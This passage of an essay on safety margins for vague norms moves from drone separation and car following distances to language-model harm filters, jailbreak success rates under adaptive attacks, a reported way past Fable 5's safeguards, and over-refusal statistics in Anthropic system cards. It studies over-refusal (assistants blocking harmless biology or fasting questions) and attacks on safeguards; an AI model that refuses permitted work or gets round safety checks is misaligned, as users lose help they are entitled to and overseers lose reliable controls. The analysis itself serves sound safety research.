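In head-on encounters, the pilots' times were close to the official 35 seconds. In encounters from behind, they wanted much more room than the standard requires. Their figures imply a closing speed of about 60 knots, which puts the official boundary roughly 6,100 feet away, less than half the distance at which they clicked. The pilots also disagreed widely. In one typical head-on scenario, the average distance was 36,100 feet and the standard deviation was 23,800 feet. They let the other aircraft come slightly closer when the display showed eight irrelevant aircraft instead of four, a difference that no formula for safe separation would take into account. Ott's pilots had no window and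 could not steer, so their clicks are only rough evidence of what pilots do in the air.

The numbers have also changed with the equipment. The standard definition requires a radar that can detect a large aircraft 6.7 nautical miles away, and such a radar is too heavy for many drones. TCAS II can't detect aircraft without transponders, so a definition for encounters with those aircraft doesn't need to be compatible with it. Researchers proposed four smaller definitions for these encounters. For small drones, AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reports a separate working definition.

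| Definition | Predicted miss distance | Time | Vertical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | 4,000 ft | 35 s | 450 ft |
| Candidate 1 | 2,000 ft | 15 s | 450 ft |
| Candidate 2 | 2,200 ft | none | 450 ft |
| Candidate 3 | 1,500 ft | 15 s | 450 ft |
| Candidate 4 | 2,500 ft | 25 s | 450 ft |
| Small drones | 2,000 ft | none | 250 ft |

Cone and colleagues ran 94,093 simulated encounters between drones and light aircraft, in which neither aircraft manoeuvred. With a radar range of 4 nautical miles, drones using the standard definition got their first alert an average of 48 seconds before they stopped being well clear, less than the required 55. Under candidate 2, the average was 58 seconds, because a smaller zone takes longer to reach. NASA also tested two definitions with smaller zones in a simulator with active-duty drone pilots and a light radar, and *An Examination of Two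 Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions* reports that the pilots performed consistently.

The alerting software in the simulations added its own margin by multiplying the miss distance by 1.519, which turns 4,000 feet into 6,076 feet, or one nautical mile. This buffer provides a few seconds' warning if the other aircraft suddenly turns towards the drone. At a range of 18,600 feet, a change of less than 2 degrees in relative course is enough to cut a predicted miss of 4,500 feet to 4,000. The buffer does not cover errors in the radar's measurements, which Cone and colleagues left for later studies.

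The researchers therefore replaced the pilots' norm more than they captured it. The official numbers reflect collision risk, TCAS, existing altitude rules and the weight of radars, and they agree with pilots' judgement best for head-on encounters. But feet and seconds still work for measuring a margin, because pilots can agree on how far apart two aircraft are even when they disagree about where "well clear" ends. These units are also related to the danger the norm is about, and an extra hundred feet changes that danger only slightly.

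### A safe following distance

Drivers have a similar norm, to keep a safe distance from the car in front, and the three-second rule is one way of putting a number on it. The rule considers only the driver's own speed. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a fuller formula for self-driving cars as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The car behind must keep at least

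d = v·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

where v is its own speed and w the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst within stated limits. The car ahead brakes as hard as B. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, accelerates at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at no less than b. If d comes out negative, no gap is necessary.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the car behind and 8 for the car ahead. The gap must be

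30 + 1 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres

compared with 90 under the three-second rule. The earlier figure of 94 metres comes from the same formula, with a car ahead that stops instantly and a car behind that brakes at 7 and does not accelerate first.

If the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this distance can't hit the car ahead. This gives "safe" a definite meaning, but somebody has to choose the assumptions.

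| Response time | Braking, car behind | Braking, car ahead | Required gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 1 s | 2 m/s² (ice) | 8 m/s² | 231 m |

Critics of the formula focus on these choices. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) analyzed the mechanics of changing slopes, road surfaces and brakes, and concluded that allowing for the worst variation can make a car far too cautious to be useful, and that in some situations no distance can be guaranteed safe. A car on an icy patch may be following one on dry road, as in the last row. The formula's designers meant the limits to be reasonable, so the vagueness of "a safe distance" is now in how hard one may reasonably expect the car ahead to brake. The IEEE's 2022 standard for such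 models lists the kinds of assumption a developer must make but does not set their values.

These choices affect the size of the gap. At 15 metres per second, the formula with the first row's values gives 38 metres, nearly twice the gap required of the heavy truck in the earlier simulation.

This problem is less serious than it looks. The rows of the table resemble admissible sharpenings, and a driver who keeps 114 metres on a dry road satisfies all of them. The parameters determine where the edge is, but they don't affect whether anyone can measure the distance to it. A car that is two metres too close is in only slightly more danger.

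### Using a classifier's score as a distance

A norm such as "do not give harmful advice" has no feet or metres. Researchers have tried to make a scale for it with a *classifier*, a program trained on labelled examples to score how toxic or harmful a text is. If γ is the highest acceptable score, then

h = γ − score

is positive for acceptable text and negative for unacceptable text, as a barrier function should be.

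Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) used this idea in *CBF-LLM*. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their filter blocks any token that would reduce h by more than a fixed percentage. If h is 0.8 and the permitted loss is 30%, the next token must leave h at or above 0.56. They combined Llama 3 with a classifier based on RoBERTa and reported that the filter reduced the number of interventions needed to keep the text as the user wanted it.

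Two papers from 2023 had already described weaknesses in this approach. *Taming AI Bots* points out that a classifier's boundary is not sharp, so a filter that relies on it can't give guarantees in general and may act too late. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* adds that a filter is only as good as its classifier, and that users' prompts can produce text unlike the examples the classifier learned from. This mismatch is like a bar owner measuring a drum kit with a meter calibrated on speech.

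Later work gave the mathematics a firmer basis without removing these weaknesses. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem about a model that a controller steers through one extra token at the start of the text. Under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier defines a valid control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. That makes such filters widely applicable. But the theorem applies to almost any smooth classifier, possibly even one that scores text for rudeness or rhyme, so it can't show that a particular classifier measures toxicity.

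Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, added an explicit margin. Their filter uses a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches a chosen margin ε:

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε))

It is also meant to restore h to a higher target whenever h falls below that target. With a margin of 0.1, a target of 0.3 and its other settings, a text at h = 0.15 must improve by at least 0.10 per unit of time.

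They tested it on a tiny model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. They defined toxicity as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a chosen safe direction, and set the threshold at 0.5. The boundary therefore lies 60 degrees from the safe direction, and the margin of 0.1 keeps the token within 53 degrees.

| | Earlier barrier filter | Filter with the margin |
|---|---|---|
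| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Trials that crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that broke the margin, no disturbance | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance of 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance of 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The margin works in this experiment, but it takes 56 times the control effort. It also fails in 1.3% of undisturbed trials, even though the proof rules out such failures. Singh and colleagues suggest this happens because the proof assumes a filter that acts continuously, while the program acts in steps. A real language model also works in steps, one token at a time, but Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models.

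The toy model has a true scale because its makers defined toxicity as an angle. For ordinary text, Singh and colleagues allow for one kind of error, the difference between the company's classifier and a smooth stand-in. Their filter needs a smooth classifier, so it can use the stand-in when the company's own is not smooth. If the two never differ by more than η, a margin of ε on the stand-in guarantees a margin of ε − η on the original. For example, if the margin is 0.1 and the classifiers differ by at most 0.04, a margin of 0.06 is left. An engineer can estimate η by running both classifiers on the same texts. The same subtraction would be valid for the difference between the classifier and the norm itself, but nobody has a figure for that difference.

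### Regions inside the model

Another approach measures distance inside the language model. As the model processes a text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, its *hidden state*, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. If harmful and harmless texts occupy different regions of this space, a text's distance from the border between them might serve as the missing scale.

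Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, enclosed the safe region in a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces. Each face is an inequality that a safe state must satisfy, and training places the faces so that texts labelled safe fall inside and those labelled unsafe fall outside. When a state leaves the polytope, the method looks for the smallest change that brings it back, and the model continues from there. The researchers trained it on the three attack methods most effective against each model and tested it on nine. The attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed.

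Two other results cast doubt on the polytope as a measure of harm. When the researchers used it to reject requests instead of steering the answers, Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, presumably because the polytope classified many ordinary exam questions as unsafe. Under many attacks, the steered Ministral also produced incoherent text. Such text is harmless, so it lowers the attacks' success rate, but it doesn't help a company that wants good advice.

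Chen and colleagues also found that classifying texts correctly is different from measuring their distance from the border. On Llama2, an ordinary neural network classified 97% of test examples correctly and the polytope 91%, but steering with the polytope gave the better defence.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replaced the flat faces with curved boundaries learned by neural networks, and used the barrier condition to correct the hidden state. They trained on 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of attacks, and tested on 80 others. They also tried an *adaptive* attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the specific defence being tested.

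| Model | Standard attacks: no defence | Polytope | Curved barrier | Adaptive attack: no defence | Polytope | Curved barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

The curved barrier nearly eliminates the standard attacks. The adaptive columns say more about the scale, because an attacker who searches for harmful answers that the defence lets through is searching for places where the score and the norm disagree. On three of the four models, such an attacker still succeeded at least a fifth of the time, and against the polytope about as often as with no defence at all. (The Gemma figure of 53% varied by 23 points between runs.)

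The polytope also did much worse on Ministral here, where 23.9% of attacks succeeded, than in Chen and colleagues' own tests, where 3.3% did. The two teams used different training attacks and somewhat different test attacks, which may explain the gap. They also disagree about the boundary's shape, as two surveyors measuring the same wall would not. Chen and colleagues got better steering from flat faces than from a neural network, while Tran and colleagues got better steering from neural networks.

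Part of the difficulty is that Tran and colleagues' training data label a whole answer as safe or unsafe, and every token inherits that label. A polite sentence that opens a harmful answer is therefore labelled unsafe. The training then requires only that the score be at least zero for safe examples and below a small negative number for unsafe ones, so a score of 2 isn't necessarily twice as far from harm as a score of 1. Cubing every score would sort all texts exactly as before but shrink a margin of 0.1 to 0.001, whereas a drone's 24-metre buffer is the same whoever measures it.

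The researchers also trained 14 separate barriers, each on one category of harm. On average, a single barrier reduced harmful answers across all the categories from 22.8% to 4.7%, and all 14 together reduced them to 0.9%. This is useful for defence, but it also suggests that a barrier trained on privacy, for example, responds to something that harmful requests have in common, rather than specifically measuring distance from a privacy violation.

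Increasing the strength of the correction shows the same looseness. On Qwen2-1.5B, the default setting left *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that the model should have answered, almost unchanged at 29%. The strongest setting raised it to 77% and cut the MMLU score from 56% to 38%. States that lay further inside the learned safe region were therefore not, on the whole, states that led to better answers. (The model's score in school mathematics halved even at the weakest setting, so the strength of the correction is probably not the cause of that loss.)

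Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee covers hidden states rather than the text itself, and that it holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended property. They tested models with at most 9 billion parameters and leave tests of the leading models to future work.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of harm have a clear border. The researchers trained a separate polytope for each of 14 categories in BeaverTails, a collection of labelled questions and answers. When the hidden states of the newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, were first re-expressed as a larger set of mostly inactive features, two flat faces worked best for 12 of the 14 categories. The table gives accuracy for some of the categories.

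| Category | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and weapons | 94% | 99% |
| Self-harm | 93% | 98% |
| Child abuse | 83% | 96% |
| Hate speech | 83% | 97% |
| Unethical behaviour | 80% | 96% |
| Misinformation | 69% | 95% |

The small model scored lowest mostly on the vaguer categories, as would be expected if vagueness made the border harder to learn. But it also scored low on child abuse, which is hardly a vague category, and the larger model improved on all of these categories, so much of the difficulty came from the small model. The larger model's error rate for misinformation was still about five times its rate for drugs and weapons. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels, so for a borderline text it measures how well the polytope predicts the annotators' decisions. Uehara and colleagues did not test the method against attacks.

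### One word apart

One user writes to the assistant that gives advice on fasting: "I take vitamins every morning. Can I fast for five days?" Another sends the same message with "insulin" in place of "vitamins". The messages differ by one word, but a person who takes insulin and stops eating can develop dangerously low blood sugar, so an answer that is adequate for the first user could put the second in hospital. A third user describes a long illness, a daily injection and a plan to go without food from Monday to Friday. This message shares hardly a word with the second, but the assistant should treat the two in much the same way.

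If we measure distance by counting changed words, the first two messages are close together and the last two are far apart. Under the norm, the reverse is true. A margin of ten words around the dangerous messages would exclude many harmless ones and still miss the third user.

A learned score should do better than a word count, since training can teach a classifier that insulin matters, but research on images gives a reason to doubt that it does so reliably. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers trained to ignore small changes to a picture, so that an attacker could not fool them by altering a few pixels. This training had made the classifiers worse at detecting changes that mattered. When the researchers made small changes that turned one handwritten digit into another, people saw the new digit but the classifiers still gave the old answer, in some cases with a mathematical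 proof that no change of that size could alter it.

The proof in such a case is valid, but its guarantee is wrong because it relies on a false assumption about the norm, that every picture within a certain distance shows the same digit. For some pictures, this isn't true. A certified margin around a piece of text would depend on the same kind of assumption, and changing one word can alter a text's meaning more than changing a few pixels usually alters what a picture shows.

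Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests and sometimes comply with harmful ones. Tran and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, many of which share words with harmful ones. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Without added defences, the four models they tested refused between 20% and 42% of these prompts. Attackers exploit the opposite mistake by rewording a harmful request until it no longer resembles the examples the model learned to refuse.

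Learned distances should produce fewer errors as models improve. Replacing Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen3.5-9B removed most of the classification errors in every row of Uehara and colleagues' table, and a still better model may place "insulin" and "vitamins" as far apart in this context as a doctor would. A filter that removes most harmful answers is worth having even if its score is not a true distance. But the score provides a margin only if texts well inside the safe region are less likely to cause harm than texts near its edge, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

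Researchers could test this directly by collecting pairs of messages that differ by one word but need different treatment, and pairs that differ in nearly every word but need the same treatment. A usable scale would put the first kind of pair far apart and the second close together, even on topics that the classifier had not seen in training. XSTest provides some of this material, because it also includes 200 unsafe prompts written as contrasts to the safe ones.

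For some topics, a company can avoid the problem by measuring something other than the text, such as the length of a fast in days. For a healthy adult, a one-day fast is further from danger than a five-day fast. If the company's doctors decide that the assistant may help with fasts of up to two days, the company can set the limit at one day and have a one-day margin. The scale is valid only for people of similar health, so the assistant still has to find out whether a user takes insulin.

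## When moving away from one boundary approaches another

The third premise of the argument for using margins with vague norms is monotonicity, the assumption that moving further from the boundary never makes things worse. This holds for a drone flying away from an airport over open country, but not for one that has to stay inside a field 50 metres square, where moving away from one edge brings it closer to the opposite one.

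### Two walls

A robot 1.2 metres wide has to drive down a corridor 2 metres wide, and its rules require it to keep 0.5 metres from each wall. It would need 2.2 metres, so it can't pass. A robot of width w can keep a margin m on both sides of a corridor of width W only if

w + 2m ≤ W

Here the largest equal margin is 0.4 metres.

Suppose the designer drops the rule for the right wall and keeps widening the gap on the left. If the robot's sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the chance of a collision changes as follows.

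| Gap on the left | Gap on the right | Hits the left wall | Hits the right wall | Hits either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.6% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m | 0.1% | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 m | 0.1 m | 0.02% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

The monotonicity assumption holds for collisions with the left wall but not for collisions overall, because moving away from the left wall means approaching the right one. In the middle of the corridor, a wider margin from either wall can't reduce the overall risk, but a better sensor can. Halving the sensor's error from 0.2 to 0.1 metres reduces the chance of a collision there from about 1 in 22 to 1 in 16,000.

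Lowering a dose can also increase harm. Clausen and Cantwell note that toxicologists debate *hormesis*, in which a substance causes a harmful effect more often at a low dose than at a higher one. If a regulator divides a tested dose of such a substance by 100, the resulting dose may harm more people. Nutrients are a more familiar case. An adult needs about 150 micrograms of iodine a day, and US guidance sets the upper limit at 1,100. Dividing that limit by a safety factor of 10 would give 110 micrograms, which is too little.

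### Steering wide of the unlawful zone

American judges say that people facing an unclear law "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", a phrase from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). Two Californian veterans had lost a property-tax exemption because they refused to sign an oath that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. California's courts had limited the rule to speech that the state could punish as a crime, but a veteran who claimed the exemption had to prove that his speech was lawful. Justice William Brennan wrote that because courts sometimes get the facts wrong, a man who must prove his innocence has to stay further from the line than one whose guilt the state must prove.

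*Speiser* was therefore about the burden of proof. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court applied the phrase to vague wording. About 200 people had demonstrated outside an Illinois high school over its treatment of black students, and a court fined Richard Grayned $25 under each of two local rules. One set an exact buffer by banning picketing within 150 feet of a school during school hours, and the demonstrators were about 100 feet away. The other banned noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session.

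The Supreme Court struck down the exact rule because its exception for labour disputes treated protesters unequally. It called the question of the vague rule close but upheld it, accepting that language can never be mathematically certain. People can judge a disturbance by its effect on normal school activity, whereas an ordinance in an earlier case had punished groups on the pavement for "annoying" passers-by, and whether a group was annoying depended entirely on who was passing.

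Losing lawful speech is a harm because the law exists partly to protect such speech. When a drone pilot turns back 100 metres early, the restriction zone still serves its purpose of keeping drones out. If protesters stay at home because they can't tell how loud they may be, neither the school's managers nor the public hears their complaint. Speakers who would pay the whole fine themselves have little reason to consider what listeners lose. In *Speiser*, the Supreme Court added that such a procedure lets a state suppress speech that it has no power to prohibit directly. Staying silent always lowers a speaker's legal risk, but beyond some point it makes society worse off.

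### Too much compliance or too little

Economic theory only partly supports the judges' prediction about how people behave. Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out when an uncertain standard makes people too careful or not careful enough in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

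Let x be the amount of a risky activity, B(x) its benefit to the person who chooses it, and L(x) the loss it causes others. A court will set a limit, which the person doesn't know in advance, and anyone above it pays for the whole loss. If F(x) is the probability that x turns out to be above the limit, the person can expect

B(x) − F(x)·L(x)

The best amount for society, x*, is the one at which a little more would add as much to the loss as to the benefit. At that point, the person has two reasons to depart from it. The probability of escaping liability, 1 − F, makes it tempting to do more. On the other hand, doing slightly less lowers the chance of paying for the whole loss. Calfee and Craswell show that people comply too much when

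F′(x*)·L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)]·L′(x*)

and too little when the inequality is reversed. (The dashes mark rates of change.)

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks set fire to fields. Suppose x trains a day bring the railway a benefit of 40x − x² and cause fire damage of x², both in hundreds of dollars. The best number for society is 10. The railway thinks the court's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range around 10.

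| Range of the court's limit | Trains a day if the railway pays for all damage | Trains a day if it pays only for damage above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 to 11 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| 8 to 12 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 5 to 15 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| 2 to 18 | 10.7 | 12.2 |

If the limit could be anywhere from 8 to 12 trains, running one train fewer lowers the chance of liability by 25 percentage points, so the railway keeps a margin. If the limit could be anywhere from 2 to 18, running one fewer lowers the chance by only 6 points, and the railway runs too many trains. If the railway pays only for damage above the limit, a slight breach costs it almost nothing, so it never has a reason to keep a margin.

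People therefore keep well away from a boundary when they are moderately unsure where it is and a small breach brings a large penalty. Speech laws often meet these conditions, because someone who goes slightly too far may face the same trial as someone who goes much too far. The model also shows that deterrence theory's standard advice, to double the penalty when offenders escape half the time, can backfire. In the 8-to-12 case, doubling would make the railway cut back to 8 trains, and the right correction is to reduce damages to 57% of the loss.

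The loss from uncertainty itself may matter more than the changes in behaviour it causes. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a rational company adjusts its compliance only slightly but loses noticeably from the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval. They say this explains why large corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. The railway would do the same, because it expects to earn about 259 with a limit somewhere between 8 and 12 but would earn 268 with a clear limit of 8.5. Society loses only about 3 out of 200 from the railway's caution under the uncertain limit.

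The model assumes that people know the odds and care only about the average result. Someone who dreads a trial would keep further away than the table suggests, and neither the model nor the two court opinions measures how much further.

### When refusing causes the harm

An AI assistant that refuses too much can cause the injuries its refusals are meant to prevent, unlike a railway that runs too few trains, which loses money but doesn't start more fires. For example, if someone who takes insulin asks how to fast for five days and the assistant declines to discuss fasting, that person may fast anyway without learning about the danger.

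Refusing to give advice on fasting is the cautious choice only when the advice would reduce the risk only a little or lead many more people to fast. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people ask about fasting and 600 will fast whatever the assistant replies. If 2% of those who fast without advice end up in hospital, refusing leads to 12 hospital stays. A careful answer might halve the risk but encourage another 200 people to fast, which would lead to 8 stays. If the answer reduced the risk only to 1.6%, there would be about 13, and refusing would be slightly safer.

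Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on safety tests of two versions of its language model, describes the same problem with illegal drugs. Mythos 5 tended to give specific guidance on drug use when it judged that the person would use drugs anyway. Anthropic says the line between reducing harm and enabling it is difficult to draw. It instructed Fable 5, the version for general use, to withhold doses, timing and combinations but still give information that could save a life in the moment. Anthropic reports a significant improvement on its own test, but the test grades the model's replies, so it doesn't measure whether drug users came to less harm.

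After XSTest, researchers built larger tests of over-refusal, such as OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 generated prompts. A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on such a test, so the result means little without a second test on harmful requests. Anthropic published both kinds in June 2026, using prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Helped with harmful requests on claude.ai | Refused harmless requests on claude.ai |
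|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.14% | 0.01% | not released there | not released there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | not released there | not released there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 0.40% | 1.71% | 0.91% |

The website claude.ai adds written instructions to every conversation. The columns not labeled claude.ai show results without those instructions, and in them, models that helped with fewer harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones. Adding the instructions has the same effect, halving Fable 5's harmful answers and raising its refusals of harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both measures when tested with the instructions.

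All these over-refusal rates are below 1%, but harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose Fable 5 receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects, of which 100 are harmful. The website's instructions would prevent between one and two harmful answers and add about 48 refusals, or 30 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If only 10 of the 10,000 were harmful, there would be about 300 refusals for each one prevented. Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and on how common harmful requests are.

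Later models have moved in both directions. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but responded badly to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

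### Partial answers and weaker models

An assistant can often give a partial answer instead of answering fully or refusing. Asked about a five-day fast, it can explain who should never fast and which symptoms mean someone should stop, without supplying a plan. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in 2025, calling it *safe completions*. It trained the model according to whether its answers were safe, instead of training it to sort questions into those to answer and those to refuse. Partial answers help because an answer can vary in more than one way, whereas the robot in the corridor can only move left or right. The assistant can leave out a detailed plan and still include the warning about insulin.

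Another way to handle this tradeoff is to have a weaker model answer, as Fable 5 does when the classifiers that check each exchange detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the weaker model was Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the cybersecurity classifiers as having a "safety margin", because the company deliberately sets them to catch requests that are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

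Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Fable 5's refusal rate was 0.01% with the rerouting switched on, but an answer from a weaker model doesn't count as a refusal, so the rate doesn't show how often users with harmless questions were sent to a weaker model.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch and doesn't show what share of harmless requests they caught, so it isn't a false-positive rate. A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, comes closer to measuring that rate. It put 120 academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through a coding tool, where a blocked question produced an error message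 instead of an answer from Opus.

| Subject (15 questions each) | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The samples are small, and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers, but 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely unless the true block rate for such questions was around 80% or more. This result is also consistent with Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

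Anthropic has since widened the margin for cybersecurity and narrowed it for biology. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In August, the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with expert advice and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

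Fable 5.1 followed in September with what Anthropic calls a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, because the model is better at hacking. It also had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A wider margin can produce fewer false positives if the classifiers have become more accurate, just as a robot with a better sensor can pass through a corridor more safely. The comparison also depends on how false positives are defined. The September document counts only blocks that Anthropic did not intend, while the June announcement used the term for harmless requests that Anthropic blocked on purpose as part of the margin.

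### When one error is much worse

Anthropic defends its wide margin in biology by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, while wrongly blocking a user only frustrates them. This kind of argument can succeed even where the monotonicity assumption fails.

Suppose the corridor's left wall is glass, and hitting it does 100 times as much damage as hitting the right one. The robot should leave 0.63 metres on the left and 0.17 on the right. This raises the chance of a collision from 4.6% to about 20%, but almost all of the collisions are now with the right wall, and the expected damage falls to about an eighth of what it was in the middle. If hitting the glass did 10,000 times as much damage as hitting the right wall, the calculation would put the robot's side beyond the right wall, so the robot should not use the corridor at all, which is similar to the decision to block nearly all of biology.

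The same reasoning gives a rule for single requests. If a request is harmful with probability p, a harmful answer causes a loss L, and a needless refusal causes a loss c, refusing is better when

p > c / (c + L)

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the assistant should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. Rerouting the request to a weaker model, instead of refusing, makes an even wider margin reasonable. If that model gives users 90% of the value and gives attackers no useful help, a needless reroute does only a tenth of the harm of a needless refusal, and the threshold falls to about 0.01%. If the weaker model can also help an attacker, rerouting prevents less harm and the threshold rises again.

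Courts reason similarly, although the law of speech puts the margin on the other side. In *Speiser*, the Supreme Court observed that every trial has a margin of error, and that the law protects a defendant's liberty by making the prosecution prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Court wanted similar protection for speakers because it considered silencing lawful speech the worse error. The state therefore has to stay far enough from the line between lawful and unlawful speech that speakers can go right up to it.

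For the defence to work, L and c have to include all the consequences of each error. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A margin that excludes such work may delay a treatment, so c can include harm much worse than frustrating a user. To address this, the company plans to give vetted researchers access to the blocked capabilities. Its argument would be stronger with an estimate of how likely misuse is. A catastrophic loss justifies blocking a request only if the chance of causing it is not vanishingly small, and a question about giraffes seems unlikely to reach any sensible threshold.

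The margin also has to prevent harm. When Anthropic investigated the technique the Amazon researchers had found, it tested eight other models on the one exploit Fable 5 had demonstrated, and all eight could produce it. Blocking that behaviour in Fable 5 therefore gave little direct protection, since an attacker could use another model. Anthropic replies that the margin absorbs attacks. Most ways of fooling the classifiers reach only the outer layer of probably harmless requests, much as a gust may push a drone into its buffer but not over the fence. That is a good reason to have some margin, but the company still has to weigh any increase against the legitimate work it would block.

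The defence fails when both errors are severe. An assistant can contribute to a suicidal person's death by talking carelessly or by ending the conversation. If the two losses are about equal, the formula puts the threshold near 50%, which rules out a wide margin on either side. Developers can then make the assistant safer only by improving its judgement or by giving it a better option than ending the conversation, such as continuing to talk while helping the person reach a crisis line.

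## Sizing a margin for a norm without failure records

The rule for refusing a request depends on p, the chance that the request is harmful, and the company usually has to guess it. The fourth premise of the argument for using margins with vague norms is that people can estimate how large the uncertainty is. Code writers could calibrate the Eurocodes' partial factors because they had weather records, broken test pieces and decades of experience with buildings. A company that tells its assistant not to give harmful advice has much less evidence. People notice when a beam breaks, but someone who faints on the third day of a fast may never tell the company, and those who hear about it may disagree over whether the advice caused it.

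### Dividing by ten

Toxicologists have a similar problem, because they can't feed people a chemical to find the dose that blinds them. Clausen and Cantwell draw on a distinction between provable risks, such as road accidents, which people can count, and unprovable ones, such as low doses of a chemical. The effects of unprovable risks are too small to observe or too hard to trace to one cause, so regulators often have to make an educated guess.

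The guess has a standard form. Toxicologists take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by several factors:

reference dose = animal dose / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

| Factor | What it allows for | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| U_A | People may be more sensitive than the animals | 10 |
| U_H | Some people are more sensitive than others | 10, at times as low as 1 |
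| U_S | A short study has to stand in for long exposure | below 10 |
| U_D | Some kinds of study are missing | 1 to 100 |
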